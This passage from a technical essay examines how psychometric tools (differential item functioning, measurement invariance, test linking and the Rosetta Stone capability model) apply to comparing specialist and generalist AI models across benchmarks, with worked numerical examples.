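*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups of models, using 81 models' responses to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark that tests whether models comply with harmful requests. After the researchers matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their overall tendency to refuse, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers instead matched models on their tendency to refuse each type of request, the groups differed on only one prompt.

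Something similar would happen with a code specialist. In the earlier example, a specialist with scores of (3, −1, −1, −1) and a generalist with (0, 0, 0, 0) have the same factor score. If an analyst matched groups of such systems on that score, the specialists would do better on nearly every code question, and most of the code test would show DIF. Matching them on code scores instead would remove most of the flags but would not establish that the code test is fair, because the code scores would include any advantage from leaked answers or a familiar format. Stewart and colleagues likewise warn that the separate scores in their own analysis can absorb real differences between developers.

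Another reason for the small number of flags is that the groups were small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Screening 398 prompts requires a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of this size, the developers' pass rates on a prompt would have to differ by around 65 percentage points to reach that threshold, so many smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. Comparing closed models with open ones produced no flags, although their average scores were 0.776 and 0.507, the situation that *Checking Equity* describes.

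In a much larger study, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. They first adjusted for ability along many dimensions, so that a family's general strength in algebra, for instance, would not count as DIF. They then kept the half of the questions on which the families differed least, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again.

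The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places 31% to 47% of the time, which is 17 to 29 percentage points more often than with random subsets of the same length. On the fifth, WinoGrande, they swapped no more often than with random subsets. No family gained consistently from the change, and an audit of the questions' content found no reliable pattern in which questions favoured which family. Differences between families therefore seem too small to affect comparisons between models that are far apart, but large enough to decide close ones.

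Model families differ in architecture, training data and developers' habits, so this result cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Zheng and Yang cite two student projects from a Stanford course that come close to addressing the question. Yiqing Liu found that choosing BBH questions by their DIF changed the gap between Llama and Qwen models. Keao Xu examined how stable the properties of questions are across architectures and generations of models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, uses DIF to find questions that function differently for people and chatbots, to help those who design educational assessments.

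No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance, meaning whether a benchmark measures the same thing in both groups, between specialists and generalists, base models and their fine-tuned versions, or reasoning and non-reasoning models. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, comes closest, with a theoretical argument that nobody can claim invariance for a benchmark like MMLU when developers have fine-tuned models to different degrees on different data. It accepts that leaderboards remain useful for ranking models, but does not accept that a rank measures ability.

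Existing comparisons between the two groups assume invariance without testing it. Hardy and colleagues write the model as y = ν + Λη + ε and use the same intercepts (ν) and question loadings (Λ) for every leaderboard submission. Their coefficient for domain-tuned models therefore depends on those intercepts and loadings being correct for such models too.

### Why specialists are hard to test

There are few independent specialists. Ruan and colleagues' data, for example, include only 14 code models, from four families. If two tests truly correlate at 0.81, a sample of 14 independent models would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.94. If the two tests have equal loadings, each loading could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is greater, because models from the same family are not independent. An analyst could therefore find no significant difference in loadings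 between specialists and generalists only because the estimates are imprecise.

Psychologists developed these statistical methods for human testing, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from those conditions. Zheng and Yang, citing this work, write that conventional estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or when the models' abilities are far from normally distributed.

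The two groups also overlap, because some specialists are built from generalists. Code Llama was trained from Llama 2 and probably kept many of its peculiarities. StarCoder has no such counterpart among the generalists. If its developer's data left it unusually weak at some kind of question, the weakness would appear only in the specialist group, and an analyst might mistake it for an effect of training on code.

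Contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data, is especially likely in a specialist's own domain, because its developer collects as much material from that domain as possible. Suppose that a code model can solve 60% of a test's questions but has seen the answers to 30% of them. If it gets every leaked question right, its score is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these 12 extra points equal 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.89 units of apparent ability at a loading of 0.9. DIF analysis could detect the leak if specialists did unusually well on only some of the code questions, but not if the whole test had leaked.

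An analyst needs the answers to individual questions to look for such a pattern, but many developers publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these answers partly because factor analysis of them can help show whether a benchmark reflects the intended ability or formatting artefacts and contamination.

Very low and very high scores can imitate a failure of invariance. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes, tests correlate only when the difficulty of their questions produces enough variance in the population. On a four-option question, a common model of the chance of a correct answer is

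P = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^−(η − b)),

where *b* is the question's difficulty. For a system whose ability equals the difficulty, the chance rises by about 0.19 per unit of ability. For one whose ability is 3 units lower, it rises by only 0.03. If the generalists were near the first point and the specialists near the second, the test's loading would look about five times smaller among specialists, even though the same equation held for everyone.

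StarCoderBase scored only 6 points above chance on Winogrande, which is close to guessing. We can learn little about a group's ability from scores that mostly reflect guessing, whether we use the curved equation or a linear one. The same problem can arise when several strong code models all solve nearly every programming question. Easier language questions and harder code questions would help more than a better statistical model.

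### Groups defined by training

Selecting specialists by their uneven score profiles can create a failure of invariance where none existed. For example, an analyst who wants more specialists might call any model a code specialist if its code score is much higher than its other scores.

Take a population in which the one-factor model holds perfectly, with loadings of 0.9 and residual variances of 0.19 on tests of code, history, law and biology. Nobody has specialised. The analyst labels a system a specialist if its code score exceeds the average of its other three scores by more than 1 standard deviation. The general factor affects all four scores equally, so it cancels out of this difference and leaves only residuals. Their difference has a variance of

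0.19 + 0.19/3 ≈ 0.253,

and a standard deviation of about 0.50. A gap of more than 1 is thus about two standard deviations, and around 2.3% of systems will have one. In a population of 591 that is about 14 systems.

For the systems selected this way, the average gap is 1.19. Three-quarters of it comes from high residuals in code and the rest from low residuals in the other subjects. The code intercept therefore appears 0.89 higher for the "specialists" than for the whole population, and the other three intercepts appear 0.30 lower. The analyst would conclude that the tests work differently for specialists, when the only cause is how the group was chosen. If the residuals were chance errors, the difference would disappear on a fresh set of questions.

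*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) has a similar problem with human students. It split them into high and low groups at the median of their estimated ability, then tested whether each exam question worked differently for students of equal ability in the two groups. But a student's group depended entirely on ability, which the analysis was supposed to hold constant. For one question, the estimated shift was 76.61 in log-odds, a difference of about 10³³ times in the odds of a correct answer. A shift this large reflects a regression that cannot separate group from ability, not a biased question.

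A definition based on training avoids this circularity. For example, the analyst could classify a model by the share of code in its training text before looking at any scores. Ideally, the analyst would also group models trained on code from the start separately from those that began as generalists, because their abilities outside code differ so much. Scores can still affect which models are available to study, because developers probably release a fine-tuned model more often when it does well on the target benchmark. The released specialists would then have inflated code residuals on average. Including unsuccessful training runs would reduce this bias, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

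### Partial invariance and the choice of anchors

When only some tests fail the invariance check, an analyst can use partial invariance, which keeps the intercepts and loadings of the other tests equal across groups and estimates separate values for the ones that fail. The tests or questions that stay equal are called anchors, and the comparison between groups depends on them. Common tests that link two different batteries also need equal intercepts and loadings across groups.

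Suppose a group of code specialists averages (3, −1, −1, −1) on the tests of code, history, law and biology, and the generalists average zero on all four. If the analyst uses history, law and biology as anchors, the specialists' average ability is −1/0.9 ≈ −1.1. Their predicted code score is then −1, so the code intercept must be 4 points higher for specialists. If the analyst uses code as the anchor instead, the specialists' average ability is 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3. Their predicted score on each of the other three tests is then 3, so those intercepts must be 4 points lower for specialists.

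Both versions reproduce the averages exactly, but the specialists are much less able than generalists in one and much more able in the other. Most analysts would prefer the version with three anchors because it needs only one exception. But that preference depends on the mix of tests, because in a battery with three coding tests and one history test, choosing the fewest exceptions would make the coding tests the anchors.

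Purification chooses anchors by a similar rule. Zheng and Yang began with all the questions, estimated the differences between families, kept the questions with the smallest differences, and repeated the estimate for three rounds. This prevents a few biased questions from distorting the ability estimate used to judge the others, but it does not help when most of the questions share a bias. Zheng and Yang do not claim that their selected questions measure ability better than the full benchmark.

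Removing every question that shows DIF could also stop the test from measuring the skill in which the specialist excels. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from school tests and found that many words associated with DIF reflected minor topics that the tests' designers had deliberately included. If specialists do better on questions about recursion than generalists of the same overall ability, they may understand recursion better. An analyst can check whether the advantage is an artefact by rewriting the questions, changing the answer format and shuffling the option labels. If the advantage remains after all three changes, it is more likely to reflect a real skill, and a separate code factor would describe it better than a biased intercept.

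An analyst judging a code specialist's breadth has good reason to anchor on the other subjects, because the aim is to find out what the model can do outside code. Dropping the code test from the ability estimate raises the standard error only from 0.24 to 0.28. The three remaining tests must still work the same way for specialists as for generalists, and comparing them can reveal only biases they do not share. If training on code had made all multiple-choice questions harder for the model to answer, three multiple-choice tests would all give ability estimates that were too low. Including a subject test with written answers could reveal this bias.

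## Putting models tested on different benchmarks on one scale

An analyst can check for invariance only when specialists and generalists have been tested on the same benchmarks, and often they have not. The developer of a code model may publish only coding results, while a generalist's scores cover science, law and long documents. To compare such models, the analyst must first link the benchmarks, which means using statistics to put their results on one scale.

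A link between two tests is always an estimate, and two tests of "reading" may cover different skills. *Technical Aspects of Links*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1999 report on American school tests, *Uncommon Measures*, compares linking to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit, but that conversion is exact because both scales measure temperature.

### Common test-takers and common items

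Two benchmarks can be put on one scale only if their results share something, such as models that took both. If ten models average 70% on one benchmark and 50% on the other, the second is harder for those models, and the analyst can use this difference to interpret the scores of models that took only one.

Shared questions can also link two tests. Suppose generalist models take one test and specialist models take another, but both groups also answer a common set of questions, called an anchor. If the generalists do better on the anchor, the analyst attributes part of the difference between the groups' scores on the main tests to ability and the rest to the difficulty of the two tests.

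Each method has practical problems when people take the tests. The National Research Council notes that students who take two tests may be tired by the second, or may pick up hints from the first. Language models don't tire, and a new session starts with no memory of the last one. A researcher with enough money and access could run every model on every benchmark, but developers withdraw old models, keep some new ones private, and rarely pay to test a code model on law.

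An anchor, the set of questions that two tests share, must match the content of both tests. Two coding benchmarks could share an anchor of coding questions, but no anchor can match both a coding benchmark and a history benchmark.

### Equating and weaker links

Psychologists use "equating" only for the strongest kind of link between scores. After equating, a score from one form of a test can replace a score from another for any purpose (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). The National Research Council distinguishes equating from three weaker kinds of link. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

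| Type of link | When it applies | Example with AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of one test, built to the same specification and equally reliable | Two random halves of MMLU |
| Calibration | Tests of the same domain that differ in length or difficulty | A 100-question version of MMLU and the full test |
| Projection | Different tests, both taken by one group | Predicting history scores from code scores |
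| Moderation | Different tests, taken by different groups | Treating the best tenth of code models as equal to the best tenth of generalists |

Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, set out a framework that separates predicting a score from aligning two scales. To align test X with test Y, the analyst matches their means and standard deviations:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

To predict Y from X, the analyst also multiplies by the correlation ρ:

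y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, scores on the old and new mathematics tests correlated at 0.81 among 596 eighth-grade students. If a student scored 2 standard deviations above the mean on the old test, alignment gives a score of 2 on the new one, while prediction gives 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Predicting the old score from 1.62 gives 1.31 rather than 2, so a table for predicting new scores from old ones can't be used in reverse.

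The alignment formula does not use the correlation between two tests, so it gives an answer even when they are unrelated. The specialist in the running example scores 3 in code and −1 in history. Alignment converts the code score into a history score of 3, and prediction, using the correlation of 0.81 among ordinary models, gives 2.4. Both are far above the specialist's actual history score.

*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* lists five requirements that the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set for equating. The tests must measure the same thing and be equally reliable. The score conversion must work in both directions, test-takers must get the same measure from either test, and the conversion must be the same in every population. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) points out that when two tests cannot be equated, the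 link between them may change from one population to another.

Code and history fail this last requirement badly in the example. Generalists average 0 on both, and their alignment matches a code score of 3 to a history score of 3. Specialists like this one score 3 in code but −1 in history, so the alignment is wrong by 4 standard deviations. When researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics test to a national one, different ethnic groups needed separate adjustments of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but even that made the link unsuitable for predicting individual students' scores.

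According to the National Research Council, differences in teaching can make a link between two tests inaccurate. If students in one state follow a curriculum that suits test A better than test B, a link based on their scores will be wrong for students elsewhere, and testing more students from the same state won't reduce the error. In AI, the counterpart of the curriculum is training data. Links also go out of date when teachers concentrate on one test, as apparently happened in Kentucky and North Carolina, where scores rose faster on the states' own tests than on the national one.

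### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks with a single equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

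Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4o's predicted score is σ(2 × −0.23) ≈ 39%, and GPT-5's is σ(2 × 0.65) ≈ 79%.

Applying the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), to both sides shows how close this is to a one-factor model:

logit(score) = α_b C_m − α_b D_b.

Capability corresponds to the factor, α_b is the loading, and −α_b D_b is the intercept. Each benchmark has the same loading and difficulty (D_b) for all models, so the equation assumes measurement invariance between specialists and generalists.

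The data came from Epoch AI's own evaluations and from outside sources. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models and 1,324 scores. A complete table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells are empty. The average model has scores on about seven benchmarks.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty (strength 0.1) discourages large parameter values.

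The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number δ to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged. Multiplying every slope by *k* and dividing every capability and difficulty by *k* also changes nothing, because

kα_b(C_m/k − D_b/k) = α_b(C_m − D_b).

Ho and colleagues therefore fix the slope of WinoGrande, the pronoun benchmark, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. This leaves 179 + 2 × 38 − 2 = 253 parameters to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

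Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, but instead fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's value can shift slightly when other models get new scores.

### Fit and residuals

The equation explains an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The mean squared error over all the scores is 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. One number per model therefore predicts scores fairly well, as expected given the strong general factor in other data.

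Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted about equally well. They then repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks removed. The estimated yearly improvement of the best models stayed near 0.55 units, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. These checks support the overall trend but provide much less evidence about a model with an unusual profile, since one model hardly affects a trend.

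Among the largest prediction errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. The pattern agrees with the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found, but both analyses used essentially the same data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

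These departures are modest for most models, but a specialist's could be large enough that its estimated capability depends on which benchmarks it is tested on. Suppose a code model performs like a model of capability 3 on coding benchmarks and capability 1 on all others. If every benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, the model scores 73% on each coding benchmark and 27% on each of the others. Its estimated capability is 3 if it is tested on four coding benchmarks, 2 if it is tested on an even mixture, and 1 if it is tested on four benchmarks in other subjects.

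Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index despite being very capable in their own domain. The equation gives this result when most of a specialist's tests fall outside its domain. But the index requires only four benchmarks, and if all four were in the specialist's domain, the score would overstate its general capability. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, partly so that developers cannot choose which scores count.

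Ho and colleagues also focused on models that were not heavily optimised for one benchmark. For example, they left out the many agent systems built specially for SWE-bench Verified. Such systems rarely have results on several benchmarks, and their estimated capability could be unrepresentative. Leaving them out is sensible for tracking general progress, but it removes some of the systems most likely to violate the one-number assumption.

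The shape of the curve also causes an error for weak results. A model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25%. Since logit(0.25) ≈ −1.1, the equation places the model 1.1/α_b units below the benchmark's difficulty, though it might be any distance below. A code model that can only guess on a science test would therefore get some credit for science.

### The data as a network

Whether the equation can compare two models at all depends on how the scores connect them. Draw a point for every model and every benchmark, and a line wherever a model has a score on a benchmark. Here G1 and G2 are generalists, and S1 and S2 are code specialists:

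```
G1 ─── History ─── G2          S1 ─── Code ─── S2
```

No path connects the left-hand group to the right-hand one. Suppose G1 scores 50% and G2 scores 73% in history, while S1 scores 73% and S2 scores 88% in code. To keep the arithmetic simple, set every slope to 1 and the history benchmark's difficulty to 0. G1's capability is then 0 and G2's is 1.

The code scores show only that S1 is 1 unit above the difficulty of the code benchmark and S2 is 2 units above it. That difficulty could be anything:

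| Code difficulty | S1 | S2 | Predicted code scores | Specialists compared with generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | −3 | 73% and 88% | Far weaker |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 73% and 88% | Somewhat stronger |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 73% and 88% | Far stronger |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. Testing another thousand generalists on history and another thousand specialists on code would not help choose between them, because no new score would link the two groups. If the slopes are also unknown, the size of a unit can differ between the groups too. Fixing one benchmark's slope and difficulty sets the scale only for the group tested on that benchmark.

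A fitting program will still print a capability for every model. If it applies a very light penalty to the squares of all the capabilities and difficulties, the three values in each group average zero in the best fit. In the left-hand group, the history difficulty is −1/3, G1 is −1/3 and G2 is 2/3. In the right-hand group, the code difficulty is −1, S1 is 0 and S2 is 1. Adding 1/3 to every value, which returns the history difficulty to 0, puts S1 at 0.33 and G1 at 0.

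The program's capability estimate would thus be slightly higher for S1 than for G1. If the penalty applied only to capabilities, both estimates would be exactly 0. The scores are the same under either penalty, so the 0.33 gap comes entirely from the penalty. In a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior (a statement of which values are plausible beforehand), the prior would determine the gap in the same way.

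Excluding models with few scores can still leave a group that shares no benchmarks with the rest. For example, twenty code models could each have scores on only the same four coding benchmarks, which no other model took. An analyst should therefore check that shared benchmarks link all the models, directly or through other models, before comparing their capabilities.

### What a bridging benchmark adds and assumes

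One benchmark taken by models from both groups is enough to connect them. Suppose that G2 and S1 also take a reading benchmark, on which G2 scores 73% and S1 scores 27%:

```
G1 ─── History ─── G2 ─── Reading ─── S1 ─── Code ─── S2
```

G2 is then 1 unit above the difficulty of the reading benchmark and S1 is 1 unit below it, so S1 is 2 units less capable than G2. G2 is at 1, so S1 is at −1 and S2 is at 0. Any other placement of the specialists would now fit the data worse.

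This placement assumes that invariance holds for the reading benchmark and that one capability determines scores in reading, history and code. S2 never took the reading test, but its position on the scale depends on S1's reading score.

If we replace the reading benchmark with a second coding benchmark, on which G2 scores 50% and S1 scores 88%, S1 comes out 2 units more capable than G2, at 3 instead of −1. Both versions fit every score perfectly, because only one benchmark links the two groups of models, through one model in each, and no other score can conflict with that link.

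With both bridges, no single capability value for S1 fits the scores. The best-fitting estimates put S1 and G2 close together and are off by about 20 percentage points on each of the four bridging scores. S1 does better than predicted in code and worse in reading. As with person fit, these residuals are more useful than the estimates themselves, so several bridges in different subjects are worth having even though they make the fit worse.

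When slopes are unknown, at least two generalists and two specialists must take the bridging benchmark. The generalists' scores determine its slope and difficulty on their scale, and the specialists' scores determine the position and unit of the specialists' scale. With only this minimum, there are no scores left to check the result.

Error also accumulates when two models are connected only through a series of benchmarks and intermediate models, as an old specialist and a new generalist might be. If each of four links had an independent standard error of 0.1 units, the comparison would have a standard error of √4 × 0.1 = 0.2 units, about the spread of the ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data.

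### How many common systems a link needs

Real links often depend on very few systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. His selected set of 62 systems includes only six with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. He used them to fit

g(new score) = a + β g(old score) + ε,

where *g* is the scale on which the analyst expresses scores. A slope β of 1 means that the new test is harder or easier by a constant amount on that scale. Any other slope means that the size of a unit has changed too.

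| Scale for the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar S-shaped conversion) | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of percentages | 1.984 |

The same six pairs of scores thus suggest a nearly constant shift on two scales and a large change of unit on the others. To see why, suppose scores of 80% and 90% on an old test correspond to 60% and 77% on a new one. On the logit scale, each new score is about 0.98 below the old one, so the slope is 1. In percentages, a 10-point gain on the old test becomes a 17-point gain on the new one, so the slope is 1.7.

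The choice of link matters most for models outside the range of the common systems. For a model that scored 50% on the old test, the logit link predicts 27% on the new one, while the percentage link predicts 9%. A specialist that does badly outside its domain could easily fall outside that range if all the common systems were strong generalists.

Under the Rosetta Stone equation, the slope on the logit scale has a definite meaning. Solving for capability on the old benchmark and substituting it into the equation for the new one gives

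logit(new) = (α_new/α_old) logit(old) + α_new(D_old − D_new).

The slope is the ratio of the two benchmarks' own slopes. Costa's 95% interval for it runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the data are compatible with equal slopes and with a difference of about 20%. He calculates that this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would require about 23 systems tested on both benchmarks.

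A revised test can change its unit even when the same organisation makes both versions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of the test. When the new horizons were plotted against the old on logarithmic scales, the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so doubling the horizon on the old version corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems.

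These sample sizes assume the same noise and spread of scores as in Costa's data. Fewer common systems could give the same precision if they were chosen from across the whole range of ability. Costa describes the MMLU comparison as a stress test, not an equating study, because MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required. His regression treats the old scores as free of error, which tends to make slopes too small.

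Testing whether a link holds among specialists would require roughly this many specialists with scores on both tests, separate from the generalists used to build the link. Ruan and colleagues' 14 code models would be too few.

### Several scales instead of one

Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all expressed on the general scale. Each index requires at least two benchmarks in its domain. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are what you would expect from a model with a general score of 160. For a specialist, the difference between the two scores is more informative than the general score alone. The cybersecurity index also uses benchmarks from outside the general index, so a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one.

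A Bayesian extension of the index, from the summer of 2026, replaces the single capability with four. It also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. The extension uses four capabilities because a single scale cannot rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

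In this version, the expected score is

f_b + (1 − f_b) σ(a_b1θ_m1 + a_b2θ_m2 + a_b3θ_m3 + a_b4θ_m4 − d_b).

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the *a*s, all positive, are the benchmark's loadings on them. d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and f_b is the score from guessing, so a model that guesses on a four-option test no longer gets credit for ability. Because the equation adds the abilities, a strong one can compensate for a weak one.

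The fitted axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering benchmarks. This version predicts left-out scores much better than one axis does, with an advantage in total log probability of about 1,000 (standard error 33). But none of the axes is specific to code. The software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro helps define the agentic axis, so a model that writes short programs well but fails at long tasks might still be hard to place.

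Placing models on several ability axes instead of one requires far more data. With one ability, the analyst has to fix two numbers, the zero point and the unit. With K abilities, the analyst can shift each axis and can also stretch, rotate or mix the axes, as long as the loadings change to compensate. That leaves K + K² numbers to fix, or 20 for four axes. Requiring positive loadings rules out many of these transformations, but not all.

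The available scores are too sparse to determine the axes without further assumptions. They fill only 6% of the table, and an average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without those assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers first assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people on every ability, but the runs still disagreed. The runs agreed on one set of axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

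The assumption about model families is reasonable for a company's successive flagship models. It would be wrong for a specialist like Code Llama if the analyst entered it as the next release after Llama 2, because its additional training made it worse at most tasks outside code. The assumption is only a soft constraint on the estimates, so enough scores would outweigh it. With few scores outside code, though, it could hide the losses the analyst wants to measure.

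The axis for older question-answering benchmarks illustrates the problem of missing connections. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024, so the positions of newer models on this axis come mostly from the prior. The researchers therefore left the axis out of their forecasts.

A code specialist with only coding scores would have the same problem on most axes. The program would estimate four abilities for it, but the estimates for puzzles and scientific knowledge would come mostly from assumptions about other models. A code model can usually answer science questions and attempt text puzzles, so testing it on a few benchmarks from each axis that many generalists have also taken would fix this.

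## Systems that share no tests with language models

A chess engine such as Stockfish takes a chess position and returns a move, and a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms. Unlike a code model, which can at least attempt a history question, neither can take most of the tests in a battery for language models. An analyst who wants to give them factor scores must first decide how to treat the missing results.

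### Zero, missing or undefined

The engine's history score could be zero, because the engine would get every question wrong. It could be missing, which implies that the engine has some level of skill in history that nobody has measured. Or it could be undefined, because the engine has no such level to estimate.

In a hypothetical example, four tests, in chess, history, law and biology, each have a loading of 0.9, and an engine scores 3 standard deviations above the mean in chess. Language models average 70% on each of the other three tests, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a score of 0% is 4.7 standard deviations below the mean.

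| Treatment of the three untaken tests | Engine's factor score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.3 |
| Fill in the population average | 0.8 |
| Enter 0% | −3.1 |
| Treat them as undefined | None |

Depending on the treatment, the engine ranks far above almost every language model, somewhat above average, or far below almost all of them. The factor score with zeros also depends on how closely the language models' scores cluster. If they averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, each zero would be 18 standard deviations below the mean and the engine's factor score would be about −14.

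Entering zeros at least reveals the engine's unevenness, because its misfit is then about 230, compared with a typical value of 3. If the analyst leaves the tests out, the engine's position is estimated from a single score and always fits it perfectly, so the unevenness doesn't show.

Zeros can also change the factor itself. Suppose that all four tests correlate at 0.81 among language models, and the analyst adds identical engines until they make up 5% of the population. The correlation between history and law rises to 0.91, because the engines cannot read and score zero on both. The correlation between chess and history falls to 0.06. Adding the engines therefore nearly removes chess from the general factor, even though the language models' answers have not changed.

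### Why the scores are missing

Leaving a test out is reasonable when the reason the score is missing has nothing to do with what the score would have been. If a laboratory saves money by running each model on a random half of its benchmarks, the scores it collects are a fair guide to the missing ones, and statisticians call such data missing at random. But the engine's history score is missing because the engine cannot answer history questions. A program that fills it in from the pattern among language models would predict a score 0.81 × 3 ≈ 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

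A system may be unable to take a test because it lacks the ability or because it lacks a suitable interface. A psychologist who tests a blind person leaves out the picture puzzles instead of scoring them zero, since the person may reason well about the same patterns in another form. A text-only language model may solve a visual puzzle once someone writes out the grid as text. An analyst can tell the two causes apart by adding an adapter that converts the input and output without doing any of the task.

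No such adapter would help the engine with history, because a program that read the question, worked out the answer and passed it through the engine as a chess move would be answering without the engine's help. A program that always answered "A" would score about 25% on a balanced four-option test, so the score for complete inability depends on the test's format. Epoch AI removes this difference in its capabilities index by rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as zero (*Included benchmarks*).

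The protein predictor is a better example of an undefined score. Biologists write each amino acid as a letter, and every letter in "When did the war start" is one of the twenty standard codes. A predictor given those 18 letters would return the shape of a short protein. It would make little sense to grade that shape as a wrong answer to a history question.

For both systems, "missing" is the hardest treatment to defend, because it assumes a hidden score that a better interface would uncover.

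Language models have interface problems of their own when they play chess. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models each play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training for reasoning lost 72% of their games on average because they failed to submit a valid action within the allowed number of attempts or turns. Reasoning models lost 24% this way. By default, a model had to request the board and the list of legal moves. When the researchers put both in the prompt instead, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini at its low setting rose from 73% to 97% (50% means equal numbers of wins and losses), so the procedure, rather than its chess, accounted for much of its lower score.

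### Giving generalists the specialist's task

Chess tests connect language models to chess engines in the network of scores, because language models can take them, whereas an engine cannot take a history test. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. The model receives the position as a line of text and answers with the starting and ending squares of its move. An engine could take the same test with almost no extra software. Epoch AI generated the positions by computer, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

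Epoch AI used Stockfish at full strength to decide which moves were correct. Stockfish would therefore score close to 100%, and any better engine would lose marks wherever it chose a different move.

To see what a common scale does with such a result, suppose that an engine scores 98% on a chess benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 2. These values are illustrative and not Epoch AI's estimates. Under the Rosetta Stone equation, the logit of the score equals the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty:

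log(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89 = 2(C − 1), so C ≈ 2.95.

For an unrelated benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, such as one on contract law, the equation then predicts

σ(2 × (2.95 − 2)) ≈ 87%.

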